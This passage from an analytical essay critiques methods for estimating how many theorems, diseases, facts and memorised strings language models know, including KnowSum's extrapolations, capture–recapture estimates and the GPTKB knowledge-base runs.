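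Changing the prompt can restore some of the variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had Qwen3 models reason in a particular language before they answered. With any single language, the diversity of the answers grew more and more slowly as samples were added, as if approaching a limit. When each sample used a language picked at random from about 100, diversity levelled off much later. A flat curve for one language therefore shows only that more samples taken in that way would add little diversity.

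## From observed outputs to the size of a model's knowledge

The estimated number of concepts changes with the prompt and the temperature, although the model itself stays the same. Li and colleagues nevertheless use such an estimate to measure how much a model knows, including what it has not yet expressed. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps, shown here for theorems:

1. Generation: send the model the same prompt thousands of times. The prompt asks for 20 theorem names and encourages variety and rare theorems.
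2. Verification: discard names found neither in Wikipedia nor in two mathematical databases, MathSciNet and ProofWiki.
3. Clustering: group the names that lead to the same page.
4. Frequency counts: count how many theorems appeared once, twice and so on.
5. Extrapolation: forecast how many new theorems 100 times as many further queries would find (t = 100), and add them to the list. The forecast uses the smoothed Good–Toulmin series with k set to 6, 8 or 10.

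The plan was to make 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each and 3,000 requests for 50 diseases each, at temperature 1 and without top-p. Disease names had to match the Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 human diseases. GPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems, 59 percent of KnowSum's estimated total of 1,189.

The table gives the theorem results for all nine models. We calculated the number of accepted mentions from the published counts and shares of the most common names. This number includes laws, lemmas and similar items.

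| Model | Accepted mentions | Theorems seen | Estimated theorems | Estimated total with laws, lemmas etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 536,000 | 702 | 1,189 | 2,410 |
| GPT-3.5 | 545,000 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,703 |
| Llama 3 70B | 488,000 | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,645 |
| Llama 3 3B | 429,000 | 1,035 | 1,331 | 2,640 |
| Mistral 7B | 17,000 | 753 | 1,194 | 2,481 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95,000 | 444 | 1,162 | 1,385 |
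| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92,000 | 120 | 201 | 293 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 570,000 | 148 | 241 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 461,000 | 100 | 515 | 478 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the estimates change how the models rank. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total, which the researchers consider plausible because GPT-4o was trained on more text. Gemini named 298 diseases and DeepSeek named 193, but their estimated totals are 306 and 752, respectively.

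GPT-4o's estimated lead over GPT-3.5 is 125 theorems, but it depends on very few of the more than 500,000 mentions in the sample. At t = 100, one more mention of a theorem that GPT-4o named three times would have lowered its estimated total by 118, as in the invented sample, and reduced the lead to 7. A second such mention would have reversed the ranking.

Some of the estimates also contradict each other. The last column of the table includes all theorems, so its estimates should be at least as large as those in the column before it, but they are smaller for DeepSeek and Gemini. Similarly, KnowSum estimates that Mistral knows 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds. For Qwen, the estimated number of diseases is exactly 763, the number on the list, so the forecast of additional diseases is zero. With weights this large, a forecast of exactly zero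 is unlikely, so the software may have replaced a negative forecast with zero.

### From t = 3 to t = 100

To test the forecasts, Li and colleagues treated a half, a third or a quarter of the responses as the sample and predicted how many new theorems the rest contained. They repeated this with 100 random shuffles, and the average forecasts closely matched the actual numbers for every model. This is good evidence for forecasts up to t = 3. The published totals use t = 100, and checking them would take three million more queries per model.

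The held-out data also provide little basis for choosing k at t = 100. At t = 3, each singleton adds 2.5 to the forecast with k = 6 and 2.8 with k = 10, so the two settings give similar results. At t = 100, each singleton adds 5.8 with k = 6 and 9.5 with k = 10.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the totals hardly rose after about t = 80. But the formula levels off at large t for any population. With k = 8, for example, a singleton's weight is 7.6 at t = 80 and 7.7 at t = 100.

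The list of theorems and the estimated total were both larger at temperature 1 without top-p than at temperature 0.7 or with top-p 0.9. Clearer instructions and longer lists also tended to increase both. The estimated total can't be the size of a fixed store of knowledge if it rises when the instructions get clearer, but it still makes sense to choose the settings that bring out the most theorems.

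### Counting headings from 340 medical questions

KnowSum's second application uses 340 biomedical questions. In one task, each model writes a search query for PubMed, a database of medical articles. If the search finds an article from the question's reference list, the model gets credit for all the subject headings that librarians have assigned to that article. In the other task, the model answers the question using passages from the reference articles. If the answer is correct, the model gets credit for all the headings of those articles.

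The question-answering task measures reading more than stored knowledge, because the prompt contains the relevant passages. A program that answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question would be credited with hundreds of headings from the questions where "yes" was right. Each model answers each question only once, so new headings come from new questions. The forecast at t = 100 covers about 34,000 further questions of the same kind, and it mostly reflects how varied their subject headings would be.

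The published totals for this task are also close to what the formula gives when it has no information about repeats. Suppose every heading on a list is a singleton. At t = 100, each singleton adds

100 · (1 − (100/101)^k)

to the forecast, which is 5.80 for k = 6, 7.65 for k = 8 and 9.47 for k = 10. The share of the estimated total already seen is then 1/6.80 = 0.147, 1/8.65 = 0.116 or 1/10.47 = 0.095, whatever the model and however long the list. Li and colleagues report shares of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10 for eight of the nine models, and each matches the k used for that model:

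| Model | k | Headings seen | Published total | Total if all were singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 1,585 | 10,710 | 10,771 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 2,222 | 14,898 | 15,100 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 2,351 | 19,965 | 20,340 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 1,850 | 15,733 | 16,006 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 1,928 | 14,270 | 16,680 |
| Llama 3 3B | 8 | 1,653 | 14,199 | 14,301 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 2,023 | 17,230 | 17,502 |
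| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 2,290 | 19,744 | 19,812 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 630 | 6,596 | 6,597 |

Other frequency counts could produce the same totals, but so many close matches would be hard to explain unless nearly all the headings were singletons. In that case, the estimated total is the length of the list multiplied by a number that depends on k. GPT-4o ranks first here, but with k = 10 Gemini would overtake it with a total of about 23,000.

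### Dream jobs for language models

The third application uses questions with no right answers. Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times for a possible use of language models, and 1,000 times what job a language model might wish for if it could dream. Claude named 696 distinct uses and Mistral 658, but their estimated totals were 3,013 and 3,155. Llama 3 3B had the most dream jobs, with 770 seen and 3,386 estimated, while Gemini named three.

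Li and colleagues counted two answers as the same if their embeddings were closer than a threshold. To set the threshold, they measured each answer's distance to its ten nearest neighbours from the same model, pooled the distances for all models, and took the median. A model's count of distinct answers therefore depends partly on which other models are in the study.

For most models, the list contained about 23 percent of the estimated total. Li and colleagues tried four thresholds, and the share stayed between 20 and 25 percent for the first six models in the table. They conclude that models in general express only a modest part of what they could generate.

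The formula could also explain this result, because k was 6 for every model here. If 72 percent of a list are singletons and the other counts follow a power law, KnowSum would give a share of 23 percent. A forecast based on the power law itself would put the total at about 28 times the length of the list, making the share less than 4 percent. A stable 23 percent is therefore compatible with very different amounts of unseen variety.

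### A case for KnowSum

Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding the theorem. They limit the method to countable items that someone can verify. They note that it would be hard to apply to things such as proof techniques, because a single proof often combines several. They also list as an open problem how to extract the items that KnowSum counts but that have not appeared in the model's outputs.

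Within those limits, KnowSum has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, which test only what their designers thought to ask. *Beyond Questions* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks and proposes judging models by what they write when asked for everything they know about a subject. A list of verified theorem names can include theorems that no examiner would have picked. It is also good evidence of learning, because a model is unlikely to produce the name of an obscure theorem that wasn't in its training data. For a user who wants suggestions but doesn't know what to ask for, the names a model produces on its own may matter more than those it would recognise.

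Even without extrapolation, the length of the observed list is therefore a lower bound on the number of theorem names a model has learned, apart from verification mistakes. Short-range forecasts are also useful for estimating what the same prompt would still produce. But we can't use the estimated totals to judge which model knows more, because they would imply that a 3-billion-parameter Llama knows more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

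A more likely explanation is that Claude gave nearly the same list every time. Fermat's last theorem, the Pythagorean theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems each appear 4,994 times in what seem, from its counts, to be only about 5,000 usable responses. DeepSeek named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 requests and still reached only 148 distinct theorems, so the smaller number of responses isn't the main reason for Claude's short list. A direct test would be to give Claude the 1,035 names on the small Llama's list and ask it to state each theorem.

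### Producing a name, recognising it and using it

Producing a name without a hint is a different ability from recognising it in a question or using what it refers to, for example by applying a theorem in a proof. KnowSum measures only the first ability. Llama 3 3B named the Sylvester–Gallai theorem 16,568 times, but we can't tell from this whether it could state the theorem.

Models can recognise answers that they almost never produce. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer to a question above every incorrect candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the model would probably produce such an answer in less than 0.3 percent of attempts. More samples might eventually include it, but the estimators cannot detect that the model ranks it first.

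Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among its likely candidates. In a test reported in the 2024 version of the paper, Llama 3 8B's most likely answer was correct for 17.2 percent of questions, but the correct answer was among its top five for 57.9 percent. Guessing may explain some of this difference, because five guesses cover many of the plausible answers to a question about, say, someone's nationality.

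Completing an answer from a hint falls between producing it unaided and recognising it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a model only the first token of the correct answer and tests whether it can supply the rest. As a control, it also tries wrong first tokens of the same kind that were equally likely before the hint. The paper cites a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, which found that frontier models are limited more by recall than by what they have stored.

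A prompt can also keep a whole type of content out of the sample. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None solved its problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 attempts. The study is small, and its author labelled all the outputs alone. The direct request also named the kind of answer required, so it tested something closer to recognition. Still, no estimator could have predicted the 75 answers from the 300 outputs, because those outputs contained no such solutions.

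A model that produces a fact in one form may not be able to use it in another. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases where GPT-4.1 had stated that one person was the spouse of another but had not stated the reverse, and asked it for the reverse. It gave the right name in 9 percent of cases, no answer in 13 percent and a wrong name in the rest. Some of the original statements were probably false, but about three quarters of GPT-4.1's statements in the same collection were true, so false statements can't account for most of the failures.

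### Memorised strings that sampling misses

For text that a model has memorised word for word, we can measure directly how much sampling misses. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorisation. A string from the training data is extractable if someone without that data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. It is discoverable if the model produces it when given the text just before it in the training data. Tests for discoverable strings therefore give the model a strong hint, while searches for extractable strings usually involve sampling the model many times.

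They compared the two on 16,647 training examples for GPT-Neo 6B, after sampling several hundred billion tokens from it:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Found by sampling | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not found by sampling | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Sampling found 1,799 of the 5,010 discoverable strings, or about 36 percent. The model had memorised the other 3,211 too, but produced them only when given their original context. An estimator applied to the sample would count these strings only if they had a reasonable chance of appearing without that context.

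Sampling also found 618 strings that the hint-based test for discoverable strings did not, perhaps because that test recorded only the model's single most likely continuation. If we treat the two methods as two captures, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 5,010 × 2,417/1,799, or about 6,730 memorised strings, of which neither method found about 1,100. The estimate is probably too low, because strings that occur many times in the training data are easier to find by either method.

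The amount of memorised text ChatGPT produces can depend heavily on the prompt. When Nasr and colleagues used prompts made of random tokens, only 0.02 percent of the tokens in its output belonged to long copied passages. They then asked it to repeat one word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it often switched to other text, some of it copied from the training data, and they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised examples for $200. About 93 percent of these examples appeared once and 4 percent twice. With 10,000 examples, Chao1 would add about 108,000 more, which fits their estimate that further queries could extract over ten times as much. An estimate based on the random-token prompts would have described a different population and would not have shown how much the second prompt could extract.

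### Asking about everything a model mentions

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the GPTKB project, which tries to find as much of a model's knowledge as possible through follow-up questions. The researchers first asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. Each fact had to be a triple, such as "Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize". The model then picked out the named people, places and things in its answers, and a program prompted it for facts about each one. The researchers stopped after ten rounds and merged relations with similar names. They had collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, at a cost of $3,500.

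*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a second run, using GPT-4.1, that produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities for $14,136. By comparison, 30,000 requests for theorems produced a few hundred names from the same company's GPT-4o. Repeating one prompt elicits only a small part of what a model can say.

The catalogue's contents also depend on the sequence of questions used to build it. When Ghosh and colleagues sorted a random sample of 1,000 entities by field, 60 percent belonged to the humanities, 24 percent to the arts and none to mathematics. By the rule of three, the full catalogue could still contain up to about 18,000 mathematical entities, but it can't be used to count the theorems that GPT-4.1 can state.

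GPTKB asks about each entity only once, so it provides no frequency counts. To see how much a single question misses, Hu and colleagues asked about Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs, the model gave about 21 facts each time and 79 different facts in total. A single run found only about a quarter of them, although some of the 79 differ only in wording. Hu and colleagues regard such catalogues as lower bounds, because a better prompt might bring out more.

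### Why a finished run can be incomplete

Neither large run ended by itself. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether smaller runs limited to one topic would. With GPT-4.1-mini, all 30 runs in English on ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40 ended by themselves. The Babylon runs took about three hours and found 1,670 entities on average.

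Ten runs on Babylon with identical settings and a temperature of zero produced different lists. The average Jaccard similarity between two runs was 0.33, so two runs of about 1,670 entities each shared about 830. Capture–recapture then gives an estimate of 1,670²/830, or about 3,360 entities, twice as many as one run found. Counting near matches in meaning raises the share of entities with a match in another run to 58 percent and lowers the estimate to about 2,860. The runs ended because they had no more names to follow up, even though they had not found everything.

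Capture–recapture probably underestimates the total here as well, at least if the names are matched correctly. If all 3,360 entities were equally likely to appear, three runs would share about 410. In three separate groups of three runs, the runs shared 689, 564 and 671. The model mentions a core of entities repeatedly and others only occasionally, and the runs agreed more on well-known entities than on obscure ones. The entities within a run also depend on each other, because the program reaches an entity only if the model mentions it in an answer about another one.

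Giordano and Razniewski stopped other runs on Babylon after 96 hours, before they had finished. The runs in Italian, German and French kept producing slight variations of existing names, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout had listed about 440,000 entities by then, over 260 times as many as GPT-4.1-mini. Its list included made-up database identifiers and Iraq's central bank, which was founded in 1947. Another model, Teuken 7B, kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name, and each version counted as a new entity. Ranking the models by entity count would put Llama 4 Scout far ahead, mostly because of items that aren't knowledge about Babylon.

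### False items

Even the catalogues from well-behaved models contain many false items. Ghosh and colleagues had another language model check a sample of triples from GPT-4.1's catalogue against web search results, and it judged 75 percent of them true. Hu and colleagues checked 100 triples by hand and also found 75 percent correct. They consider "belief base" as good a name for such a collection as "knowledge base".

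Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75 percent with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The comparison is not quite fair, because MMLU is multiple-choice. A model can get a question right by recognising the answer or guessing, whereas GPTKB requires it to produce the fact.

The effect of a mistake depends on whether one counts facts or entities. Among 50 triples that Ghosh and colleagues could not verify, 32 had the wrong object, such as a congressman from the wrong district. These mistakes add false facts but usually no false entities. Only nine had a subject that was invented, ambiguous or very obscure. In the catalogue as a whole, web searches could not confirm about 11 percent of the entities, or nearly 700,000. Aliases add at least another 2 percent to the count.

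Invented items can inflate an estimate more than they inflate the list, because a model can make up a different name each time. GPT-4o-mini's catalogue includes fictional characters called "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", a series that could continue indefinitely. Suppose 20 of the 60 singletons in the hypothetical sample of 1,000 answers are false. Without them, the list has 130 concepts and Chao1 adds 40, for a total of 170 instead of 240. Multiplying 240 by the share of listed concepts that are true (87 percent) would give 208, which is still too high. It is better to verify the items before estimating, as KnowSum does.

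But verification also introduces errors. Two of the most common "theorems" that KnowSum accepted from Mistral were "List of Theorems" and "Theorem". For diseases, KnowSum accepts names that are at least 90 percent similar to an entry. "Maturity-onset diabetes of the young type 1" and the same name with "type 2" differ in one character out of 43, so KnowSum may well treat them as one disease. This could be why such a rare condition was the most common answer from two of the models, and why Llama 3 3B mentioned it 3,013 times in 3,000 responses.

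A strict reference list causes the opposite problem. Web searches confirmed 85 percent of the entities in GPT-4.1's catalogue, but only 43 percent had an entry in Wikidata. A rule that accepted only Wikidata entries would discard about half of the confirmed entities, probably the more obscure ones.
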